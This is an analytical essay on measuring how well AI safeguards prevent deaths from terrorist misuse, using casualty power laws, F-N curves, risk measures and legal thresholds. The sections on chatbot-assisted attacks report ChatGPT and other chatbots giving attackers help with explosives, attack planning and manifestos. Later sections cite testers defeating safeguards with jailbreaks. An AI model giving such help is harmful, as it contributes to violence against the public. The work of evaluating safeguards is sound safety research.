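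On December 14, 2025, two gunmen attacked a community celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Sixteen people died, including one of the gunmen, according to Vision of Humanity's *Gun ownership and peacefulness*. Chapman (2026) writes in *Decent law abiding shooters pose no public risk oh wait* that one of the attackers had a licence and six registered weapons. Chapman now counts two mass shootings since Port Arthur, the Bondi attack and the 2018 killing of six members of a family in Western Australia. The table combines this update with *Australia's 1996 Gun Law Reforms* (Chapman, Alpers and colleagues, 2006), which counted 112 deaths in the 13 earlier shootings.

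| | 18 years up to Port Arthur | Afterwards, without Bondi | Afterwards, with Bondi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass shootings | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Victims killed | 112 | 6 | 21 |
| Fall in shootings per year | – | 95 percent | 91 percent |
| Fall in deaths per year | – | 97 percent | 89 percent |

The Bondi shooting more than tripled the number of deaths since the reform, but the fall in shootings is still too large to attribute to chance. If the risk had stayed constant, the chance of at least 13 of the 15 shootings falling in the first 18 of the 48 years would be about 1 in 8,000. Chapman leaves out a shooting in Darwin that killed four people in 2019, while Straight Arrow News' *Australia has strict gun laws* cites four shootings since 1996. With four shootings since the reform, the chance is still only about 1 in 800.

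Mass shootings did become rarer in Australia, but it is less certain that the law caused this, or did so alone. *Australia has learned valuable lessons from its own shooting tragedies* (Gillespie, 2025) compares Australia with New Zealand, which changed its laws less after a shooting killed 13 people there in 1990. In 2019, a licensed gun owner carried out the Christchurch attacks. This fits the view that Australia's stricter law worked, but the comparison is with only one other country.

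### Attacks in which the attacker used a chatbot

Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* reports that by November 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence. The organisation linked these cases to more than 70 deaths, or a little over two per case.

One of the deadliest attacks was the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died. A Mother Jones investigation, described in Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026), found that the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months before the shooting but did not alert the police, so this case would have looked like a success in a count of banned accounts.

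Chatbots played different roles in other cases. Police described the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Indian investigators say the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about rockets and explosive mixtures from YouTube and ChatGPT. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto, according to the German broadcaster DW. Help with a manifesto doesn't make a stabbing more deadly, so we can't infer how many deaths AI caused from the number of attackers who used it.

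A single doubtful case can also change the total considerably. A study described in The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) includes a January 2025 California wildfire that killed 12 people, because the suspected arsonist allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. Those 12 deaths would be about a sixth of a total of 70.

Public cases probably miss much of the use of AI by organised groups. The researcher Antonia Jülich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, both of the group's factions have dedicated AI units, and members use chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and build more powerful explosives. Nobody knows how many of the group's victims would have survived without this help.

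The small death tolls so far don't show that AI-assisted attacks have a light tail. In the MIPT database, about 8 percent of deadly attacks killed at least 10 people, and under the fitted power law about 4 percent of those would kill at least 100. Even if all 30 cases were deadly and followed this pattern, we would expect only about 0.1 attacks with 100 deaths or more, with a 90 percent chance of seeing none.

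### Whether conventional attacks deserve equal attention

Because all of these cases involve ordinary weapons or fire, some analysts think AI developers worry too much about pathogens. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that conventional attacks are the most likely kind of AI-enabled terrorism and should get priority similar to that given to pathogens. Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed 5 people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

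Byman and Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, also expect AI to help mainly less capable attackers, but only modestly. Many attacks fail because the attackers panic, lack experience or organise badly, and a chatbot can't fully make up for that.

Priority depends on how many people an attack could kill as well as how likely it is. Terrorists killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2025. If AI raised that number by 10 percent, about 560 more people would die each year. AI would add as many expected deaths if it raised the yearly probability of an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people by 1 in 4,500. Righetti's estimate of the increase, for an AI system without safeguards, is about 40 times that. Based on expected deaths, conventional attacks and epidemics would therefore deserve equal priority only if Righetti's estimate were far too high or AI increased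 deaths from conventional attacks by much more than 10 percent. Either is possible, given how uncertain the estimate is.

A developer also has to consider how many deaths its safeguards could prevent. Instructions for conventional attacks are widely available, and an attacker can often use a downloadable model instead of the developer's. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects terrorists to use downloadable models to guide simple autonomous weapons, and recommends protecting likely targets as well as monitoring for misuse. Fishman, who co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, doesn't consider terrorism the most profound risk from AI but thinks it deserves more attention than it gets. That claim is easier to defend than giving terrorism equal priority, because people are already dying in such attacks and a few years of data could show whether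 countermeasures work.

### When small events tell us about large ones

Seismologists learn about large earthquakes by counting small ones. In many regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, and the same movement of the Earth's crust produces both small and large ones. If attacks worked the same way, a fall in small attacks would be good evidence of a fall in large ones, and researchers would not need to wait centuries to detect it. Clauset and Gleditsch note that a single power law for conflicts of all sizes would imply that similar social and political processes produce both the common small conflicts and the rare catastrophic ones.

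But the pattern can change with the size of the conflict. Lewis Fry Richardson found an alpha of about 2.4 for deadly conflicts with up to about 1,000 deaths and 1.5 for larger ones, as Fagan and colleagues recount. Someone who knew only the smaller conflicts would expect 1 in 16,000 conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths to kill a million people or more. With an alpha of 1.5, the figure is 1 in 32. Clauset finds that the power law for wars between states holds only above about 7,000 battle deaths, and suggests that different processes may produce the smaller wars.

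When we assess AI misuse, we can learn something about large shootings and bombings from small ones, because the attackers face similar obstacles. We can learn very little from them about engineered epidemics, which require different skills and materials and spread without further effort by the attacker. A safeguard could halve the number of AI-assisted shootings without changing the chance of a pandemic.

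### What foiled plots and near misses add

Failed attempts at the same kind of attack are more relevant than successful attacks of another kind, and they are more common than catastrophes. In Righetti's model, about one in five releases of a virus causes an epidemic. If we could observe every release, including those that cause no epidemic, about 67 years without a release would provide as much evidence as the 333 years. If we could also observe an earlier stage that leads to an epidemic once in 100 times, 3.3 years without a case would provide the same evidence.

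We can estimate the risk of an epidemic from near misses only if we know how often such plots would have caused one if nobody had stopped them. For biological attacks, that number is a guess. It could also rise if AI helps attackers with the later steps.

Plots are also hard to observe. In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help, according to ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*. Arrests like this reveal plots that would never appear in a casualty record. But police probably catch careless attackers more often than skilled ones, and a rise in arrests may mean more plots or better policing. The number of people a plotter hoped to kill is also a poor estimate of how many would have died.

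To judge a safeguard by a failed plot, we need to know why the plot failed. If an attacker gives up because no AI system will help, the safeguard probably stopped the attack. If a chatbot helps someone build a bomb that then fails to explode, nobody dies, but the safeguard has failed as completely as it would have in a deadly attack.

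## Measures of safeguard success that register the tail

Detecting a change in the risk of an epidemic from casualty records would take centuries. Judging a safeguard sooner requires combining tests of the safeguard with a model of who attacks and how many people they kill. Several measures can summarize the result, and they can rank safeguards differently. The table applies three of them to Safeguards A and B, the invented pair in which A stops mostly novices and B stops only skilled attackers.

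| Per century | No safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 6.7 (93 percent fewer) | 99 (1 percent fewer) |
| Expected deaths | 10,490 | 9,025 (14 percent fewer) | 5,490 (48 percent fewer) |
| Expected number of attacks that kill over 1,000 | 2 | 1.8 (10 percent fewer) | 1 (50 percent fewer) |

The last two rows agree closely because the two skilled attacks cause 95 percent of the deaths. The rows would differ more if medium-sized attacks caused a larger share.

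### Expected casualties avoided

The most direct measure is expected deaths per year without the safeguard minus expected deaths per year with it. By this measure, safeguard A prevents about 15 deaths a year and safeguard B prevents 50. Calculating this for a real safeguard requires knowing how many people attempt an attack, how many succeed with and without the safeguard, how many people each success kills, and what attackers do after a refusal.

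The percentage reduction requires less information, because a developer could be wrong by a factor of ten about the number of attempts and still get the percentage right. But an error about which attackers kill the most people would distort the percentage, and such errors are likely. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers, the answers varied much more for quantities, such as the damage per attack, than for probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

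If the tail index is 1 or less, the estimate of deaths avoided also depends largely on the assumed maximum size of an attack.

### Stopping rates by attacker skill

A developer can avoid some of these guesses by reporting a separate stopping rate for each group of attackers. Anyone with an opinion about who causes the deaths can then combine the rates:

fraction of deaths avoided = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

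r is the fraction of a group's attacks that the safeguard stops, and w is that group's share of expected deaths without the safeguard. For A, the sum of w × r over the two groups is 0.047 × 0.95 + 0.953 × 0.10 = 14 percent, which matches the result from the covariance formula.

Rough weights are enough to choose between A and B. A avoids more deaths than B if skilled attackers cause less than about 70 percent of expected deaths, so we only have to judge whether their share is more likely to be above or below that.

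In Righetti's model with AI help, people with biology doctorates start about 21 percent of epidemics, STEM graduates 60 percent and everyone else 18 percent. Suppose a safeguard stops 20 percent of the epidemics that the doctorate holders would start, 80 percent of those from STEM graduates and 95 percent of those from everyone else. It then prevents about 70 percent of the expected deaths, because Righetti gives every epidemic the same death toll. If it also stops those percentages of each group's attempts, and people who couldn't make the virus are as likely to try as those who could, it stops 91 percent of all attempts, since most attempts come from the large group with the least training.

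Judging safeguards by their worst rates, without weights, would favor A over B even though A prevents far fewer deaths, because A's worst rate is 10 percent and B's is zero. This method counts a failure against people who kill five the same as a failure against people who kill 5,000.

The formula also assumes that a group's stopping rate is the same for its small and large attacks. If the safeguard stops a trained biologist who would have caused a local outbreak but not one who would have caused a pandemic, the formula overstates the benefit. The developer then has to divide the group further.

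### Exceedance probabilities

The exceedance probability for 1,000 deaths is the chance of at least one attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If skilled attacks happen at random, this probability over a century is 86 percent without a safeguard, 83 percent with A and 63 percent with B. Over a single year, it is 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0 percent, so A lowers it by about 10 percent and B by about 50 percent. A short period therefore shows each safeguard's effect more clearly, as it did for the forecasts of attacks as large as 9/11.

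Estimating this measure requires fewer guesses than estimating expected deaths, because nobody has to estimate how far above the stated number an attack might go. Its main weakness, as with the forecasts of epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, is that it doesn't register reductions in deaths above that number. Suppose a safeguard keeps attackers from choosing the deadliest pathogens, and an attack that would have killed a million people kills 2,000 instead. The probability of an attack with over 1,000 deaths doesn't change, although the safeguard has prevented almost all the deaths.

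### The F-N curve

Safety engineers avoid choosing a single number by plotting the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people, for every N. Both axes of this F-N curve are usually logarithmic. If attacks follow a power law with tail index a, the curve in the tail is a straight line:

F(N) = λ × (N / x_min)^(−a)

With 25 severe attacks a year, a tail index of 1.4 and a tail that starts at 10 deaths, we would expect 2.6 attacks a year that kill at least 50 people, one that kills at least 100, and 0.04 that kill at least 1,000. These rates form a straight line when plotted against the death toll on logarithmic axes. A safeguard that stops 90 percent of attacks of every size lowers the whole line by a factor of ten, while one that stops a larger share of attacks at some sizes than at others changes the line's slope or bends it.

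The curve's value at N = 1 is the yearly number of attacks that kill anyone. The sum of its values over all N is the expected number of deaths per year, because an attack that kills five people counts once at each N from 1 to 5.

| | F from 1 to 5 deaths | F from 6 to 5,000 deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1.00 | 0.020 | 5 × 1.00 + 4,995 × 0.020 = 104.9 |
| Safeguard A | 0.067 | 0.018 | 5 × 0.067 + 4,995 × 0.018 = 90.2 |
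| Safeguard B | 0.99 | 0.010 | 5 × 0.99 + 4,995 × 0.010 = 54.9 |

A lowers the left end of the curve a great deal and the right end hardly at all, which is easy to see when the two curves are compared. But drawing a real curve requires estimating how often attacks of every size occur, including sizes nobody has observed, and a smooth line can make those guesses look like measurements.

### Why a limit on the curve can mislead

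Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has a limit of this kind. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a cluster of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable after Parliament had discussed the dangers and the operators had made improvements.

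HSE admits that the method has drawbacks, and it restricts the limit to major industrial installations. The limit may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so we can't simply apply it to AI developers. It also applies to one site at a time. A country with 1,000 sites exactly at the limit would have such an accident about once every five years.

To extend a limit from 50 deaths to other numbers, engineers draw a criterion line across the F-N diagram and require the curve to stay below it. Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines* that if the line has a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on it. If we extended HSE's limit this way, the product would be 50 / 5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year, so the limit for accidents with 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 100,000 a year.

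Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. The reason is that only the point where the curve comes closest to the line, or goes furthest above it, affects the verdict. We can write this as a score:

v = the largest value of F(N) / C(N)

C(N) is the criterion line, and a system is tolerable if v is no more than 1.

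This can be unreasonable. Suppose the line is C(N) = 1/N. One system has an accident once in 1,000 years that kills 1,000 people, and no other accidents. Another has accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, at the frequencies on the line. Both score 1, but the expected toll is one death a year for the first system and about 7.5 for the second.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a counterexample that shows the inconsistency:

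1. System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, each of which kills 10 people. Its score is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it is just tolerable.
2. System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year, each of which kills 100. Its score is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it is just tolerable too.
3. If a regulator assesses them together, the combined allowance is 1/N + 1/N = 2/N.
4. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill at least 10 people and 0.01 that kill at least 100. The combined score is the larger of 0.11 × 10 / 2 and 0.01 × 100 / 2, which is 0.55.

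Two systems that are each exactly at the limit therefore score only 55 percent of the limit when assessed together, although neither has become safer. If two AI developers in this position merged, the new company could let both kinds of accident become 80 percent more frequent and still pass.

The heavy tail adds another difficulty, because its index determines which attacks set the score on a line with a slope of −1. Under a power law with index a, F(N) × N is proportional to N^(1−a). With an index of 1.4, the product falls as N grows, so the score depends on the smallest attacks in the tail. With an index of 0.5, the product rises, so the score depends on the largest attack the modeller considers possible. A regulator who used the line for both bombings and pathogens would be judging them by opposite ends of their curves.

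Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility instead, which is the average harm from accidents, with large ones weighted however people want. This measure uses the whole F-N curve, and the expected harm of two systems together is the sum of their separate expected harms. The F-N curve is still a good way to display a risk, but the objection is to making decisions by comparing it with a line.

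### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks face a similar problem, because rare large losses can ruin them. They commonly use value at risk, the loss they have a stated probability of not exceeding over a given period. For attacks, the 99 percent value at risk is the yearly death toll that attacks would exceed in only 1 year out of 100. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 1 percent.

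Both measures go wrong for Safeguard B.

| Deaths per year | No safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent value at risk | 5,005 | 5,000 | 35 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 percent of years | About 5,100 | About 5,100 | About 5,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5 percent of years | About 2,000 | About 1,800 | About 1,000 |

Measured by value at risk, B nearly eliminates the danger, because it lowers the chance of a skilled attack in any one year from 2 percent to just under 1 percent, and value at risk leaves out the worst 1 percent of years. If B stopped 49 percent of skilled attacks instead of 50, its value at risk would be 5,000.

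Measured by expected shortfall in the worst 1 percent of years, B achieves almost nothing. Without a safeguard, skilled attacks occur in about 2 percent of years. B halves that share, but the remaining years with attacks are still enough to fill the worst 1 percent. Expected shortfall shows B's effect properly only if the fraction of years it averages over is larger than the chance of a catastrophe, as in the last row.

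These jumps come from the example having only two sizes of attack. Under a power law, both measures change smoothly. For the year's largest attack, the 99 percent value at risk is the 99th percentile from the earlier example, about 2,660 deaths. The expected shortfall is a fixed multiple of this:

expected shortfall ≈ value at risk × a / (a − 1)

With an index of 1.4, expected shortfall is 3.5 times the value at risk, so the average toll of the largest attack in the worst 1 percent of years is about 9,300. With an index of 1.1, it is 11 times the value at risk. The ratio shows how much of the danger lies beyond the value at risk, but it also makes expected shortfall very sensitive to the index. With an index of 1.4, a safeguard that stopped 90 percent of attacks regardless of size would lower both measures by about 81 percent, while expected deaths would fall by 90 percent.

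Like the mean, expected shortfall is infinite when the index is 1 or less, unless attacks have a maximum size. With an index of 0.5 and a value at risk of 10,000 deaths, the expected shortfall is about 620,000 if no attack can kill more than 10 million people, and about 6.3 million if the limit is a billion. Value at risk is easier to estimate because it hardly depends on the limit, but for the same reason it does not measure how deadly the worst attacks could be.

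#### Coherent measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, propose four properties that a measure of risk should have. Translated from money to deaths, they are roughly these:

- Monotonicity: if one threat kills at least as many people as another in every possible outcome, it has at least as high a risk.
- Homogeneity: doubling every death toll doubles the risk.
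- Translation: adding a certain 10 deaths to every outcome raises the risk by 10.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two threats together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk fails only the last of these four properties. Suppose two developers' models each create a 0.9 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Each developer has a 99 percent value at risk of zero deaths. Together they create a chance of about 1.8 percent, so their joint value at risk is 10,000 deaths. A regulator who checked each developer separately would conclude that neither posed any risk. Expected shortfall and expected deaths have all four properties.

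Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, reply that the failure rarely matters in finance. They prove that value at risk is subadditive far enough out in the tail if the tail index is above 1, and for most financial assets the index is between 3 and 5. For two independent threats with the same power-law tail, the joint value at risk is about 2^(1/a) times that of either one, where a is the tail index. If each has a value at risk of 1,000 deaths, the joint figure is about 1,640 with an index of 1.4, which is less than the sum of 2,000. With an index of 0.5 it is about 4,000, which is twice the sum.

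Their defence therefore covers conventional terrorism, where the usual estimates of the index are above 1, but not threats with tails as heavy as some people fear for pathogens. They concede that such "super fat" tails need special treatment. They also note that banks had been slow to adopt expected shortfall, largely because it is hard to check against actual losses. That problem is even more serious for biological attacks.

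### Whether one large attack is worse than many small ones

One attack that kills 1,000 people adds as much to expected deaths as 1,000 attacks that kill one person each. Some people think the single attack is worse. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with dangerous substances, quotes a policy that decisions about when a safety measure costs too much should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE adds that comparing only costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, while society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

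One reason to give each death more weight in a very large attack is that such an attack can do harm beyond its victims. It can overwhelm hospitals, bring down a government or start a war. This is an argument for adding those harms to the estimate, but it doesn't show that each death matters more when others die at the same time.

An argument against giving large attacks extra weight is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a government counts an attack that kills N people as N^1.2 units of harm, so an attack that kills 1,000 counts as about 4,000 units. If it can prevent either that attack or 2,000 attacks that kill one person each, which count as 2,000 units in total, it will prevent the large one, and 1,000 more people will die. That may be the right choice if the large attack's indirect harm is great enough, but people at risk from the small attacks could reasonably ask for evidence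 of that harm.

To calculate how the weight affects A and B, let the harm of an attack be N^k, where N is the number of deaths.

| k | Meaning | Harm avoided by A | Harm avoided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every attack counts the same | 93 percent | 1 percent |
| 0.5 | Large attacks count for less than their deaths | 62 percent | 20 percent |
| 1 | Every death counts the same | 14 percent | 48 percent |
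| 1.2 | Large attacks count for somewhat more | 11 percent | 49 percent |
| 2 | Large attacks count for much more | 10 percent | 50 percent |

A does better than B only if k is below about 0.69. Counting attacks is the extreme case in which the number of victims doesn't matter at all, a position hardly anyone would defend. Counting every death equally is enough to prefer B, so we don't have to settle whether large attacks deserve extra weight.

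Extra weight can also make the expected harm infinite, because under a power law the average of N^k is finite only if k is smaller than the tail index. With an index of 1.4, squaring the death toll has this effect, and the result again depends on the assumed limit. HSE acknowledges that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing different kinds of death. Until there are, it seems best to report expected deaths without extra weight, alongside the frequency of very large attacks.

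### The time a skilled team needs

All of these measures depend on how often the safeguard stops skilled attackers. Testers can't observe that rate directly, but they can measure how long a skilled team takes to get harmful answers, or how much it spends. This test requires no model of terrorism or estimate of deaths, and a developer can repeat it on every new system.

To convert hours into a stopping rate, we need to know how long attackers persist. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the remaining skilled attackers give up after every 40 hours of failure. A safeguard that takes t hours to defeat then stops

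1 − 2^(−t / 40)

of them.

| Time to defeat the safeguard | Skilled attackers who give up |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.3 percent |
| 7 hours | 11 percent |
| 40 hours | 50 percent |
| 200 hours | 97 percent |

The first two rows use the times the UK AI Security Institute reported for two systems released six months apart. On this assumption, the 40-fold increase in time stops only one skilled attacker in nine. On the same assumption, a skilled team would take about 6 hours to defeat Safeguard A and 40 hours to defeat Safeguard B.

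Real attackers with a serious plan may be much more patient. In Righetti's estimates, about a third of the lone attackers who spend a month on a biological plot go on to spend three months. If those figures are right, a delay of one working day would stop very few of them, and a safeguard would have to hold out for weeks or months. The length of the delay can also be misleading because a team may publish its jailbreak, after which others need only minutes, or switch to a less protected model. The measure also leaves out novices, who may cause much of the harm.

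### Harm thresholds in law

California and New York have both put casualty thresholds into law. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.

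The text of New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate (2026) has almost the same definition. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a law on advanced AI too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

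HSE's criterion also uses the number 50, but pairs it with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The American definitions set a severity but no probability. They require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so a developer can't tell from them whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is acceptable. The New York law requires large developers to explain publicly how they assess and reduce such risks and how they use outside parties to check that the reductions work, but it lets developers choose the measure.

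The New York definition excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't use the exclusion merely because a rival's model, or a downloadable one, would give the same answer. This prevents developers from excusing themselves by pointing to each other's models, but it also means the law counts some help that an attacker would have obtained anyway.

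#### One incident or a whole year

A safeguard can meet a limit on single incidents and fail a limit on the yearly total, or the reverse. If AI helped with 40 attacks in a year that each killed 20 people, 800 people would die, but no incident would reach the threshold. If it helped with one attack in ten years that killed 60, that attack would pass the threshold, though the average would be only six deaths a year. Under the single-incident limit, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would count the same as an attack that killed 60.

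Under the power law for conventional terrorism, with an index of 1.4, attacks that kill 50 people or fewer cause about 47 percent of the deaths in severe attacks. These attacks fall below the threshold unless they also seriously injure enough people. The mismatch would be smaller for pathogens, since almost all of the expected deaths come from events that kill far more than 50 people.

Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion in additional yearly harm from cybercrime, of which less than 0.02 percent comes from the kinds of attack that cost over $1 billion each. They point out that their estimate and SB 53's $1 billion threshold also cover different losses, because the estimate builds on a total for cybercrime that includes spending on defence, while SB 53 counts only damage to property.

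California's legislators changed how harm from separate attacks counts toward the threshold in SB 53. An early draft set the threshold at more than 100 people but covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. By the time of the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*, the number was 50 and only the single incident remained. The change made the law stricter for one large attack but more lenient for a campaign of small ones. Ten attacks by the same group that killed 15 people each might have qualified under the draft, but they don't under the final text unless a court treats them as one incident. That decision could matter a great deal for an attack like the one on October 7, which struck dozens of places in one day.

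### Thresholds in company policies

AI developers' safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared how three developers word their thresholds for cyberattacks.

| Developer and date of policy | Threshold for cyberattacks | Number of deaths or dollars in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None, though it still tests for these abilities | None |
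| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | None |

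Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to a measure of expected harm. It also specifies a baseline, a world without generative AI. OpenAI's thresholds depend only on a model's abilities, so a very capable model that few criminals had access to could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

For biological weapons, Anthropic's distinction between people with basic training and expert-backed teams is a step towards reporting by skill.

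### What the published figures measure

The figures on safeguard strength from late 2025 and 2026 belong to different links in the chain from a query to a death.

| Figure | What it measures | What it would take to estimate deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate of harmless replies for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Queries | The share of attacks that refusals prevent, by attacker skill |
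| FAR.AI's ranking of safeguards (2026) | Evasion by testers | Attackers' persistence, and their choice of other models |
| The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks for every system it tested (December 2025) | Whether experts can evade the safeguard at all | How many attackers could do the same |
| The Institute's increase from 10 minutes to over 7 hours (December 2025) | Time for a skilled tester | The share of skilled attackers who give up within that time |
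| Anterola and colleagues' 40 percent less harm from low-skilled attackers and 55 percent less from states (July 2026) | Harm avoided, by attacker skill | Measurements to replace the assumed values, and deaths instead of dollars |

One of the Institute's findings suggests that safeguards always fail, and the other suggests that they are improving fast. Both can be true because the first concerns whether an expert gets past the safeguards and the second concerns how long that takes. Neither finding is a stopping rate, and nobody has measured any of the figures in the table that have the right form for the weighted formula.

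### The case for counting attacks

There is a good case for continuing to count attacks, because the alternatives can fail in so many ways. If safeguards stop the same share of attacks at every level of severity, the percentage fall in attacks equals the percentage fall in expected deaths. Counts also provide evidence sooner, since the higher the death toll we look at on the F-N curve, the longer we have to wait for the same amount of evidence. The table assumes 25 severe attacks a year and a tail index of 1.4. Observing 25 attacks lets us estimate their frequency with a standard error of about 20 percent.

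| Attacks that kill at least | Years to observe 25 of them |
|---|---|
| 10 people | 1 |
| 50 people | 10 |
| 100 people | 25 |
| 1,000 people | 630 |

A count is also harder to manipulate. A developer that reported expected deaths avoided could choose the exponent, limit and weights that made its safeguard look best, and outsiders would struggle to prove any of those choices wrong. The number of people who died in an attack that used a developer's model is public record, at least when investigators find out that the model was used.

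Refusal rates lack these advantages of counting successful attacks. There are no successful biological attacks to count, so the choice is between a model that relies on many assumptions and a proxy.

Counts of stopped attacks are safest to rely on when the developer has checked that the safeguard works about as well against skilled attackers as against novices. That check can take only a few tests when the difference is large. If a safeguard stopped 95 percent of skilled teams, the chance that three out of three would get past it is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Against Safeguard A, which stops only 10 percent of them, three out of three would succeed 73 percent of the time. A developer that hired three such teams would probably learn within weeks that the share of all attacks A stops, 93 percent, was a poor guide to how many deaths it prevents.
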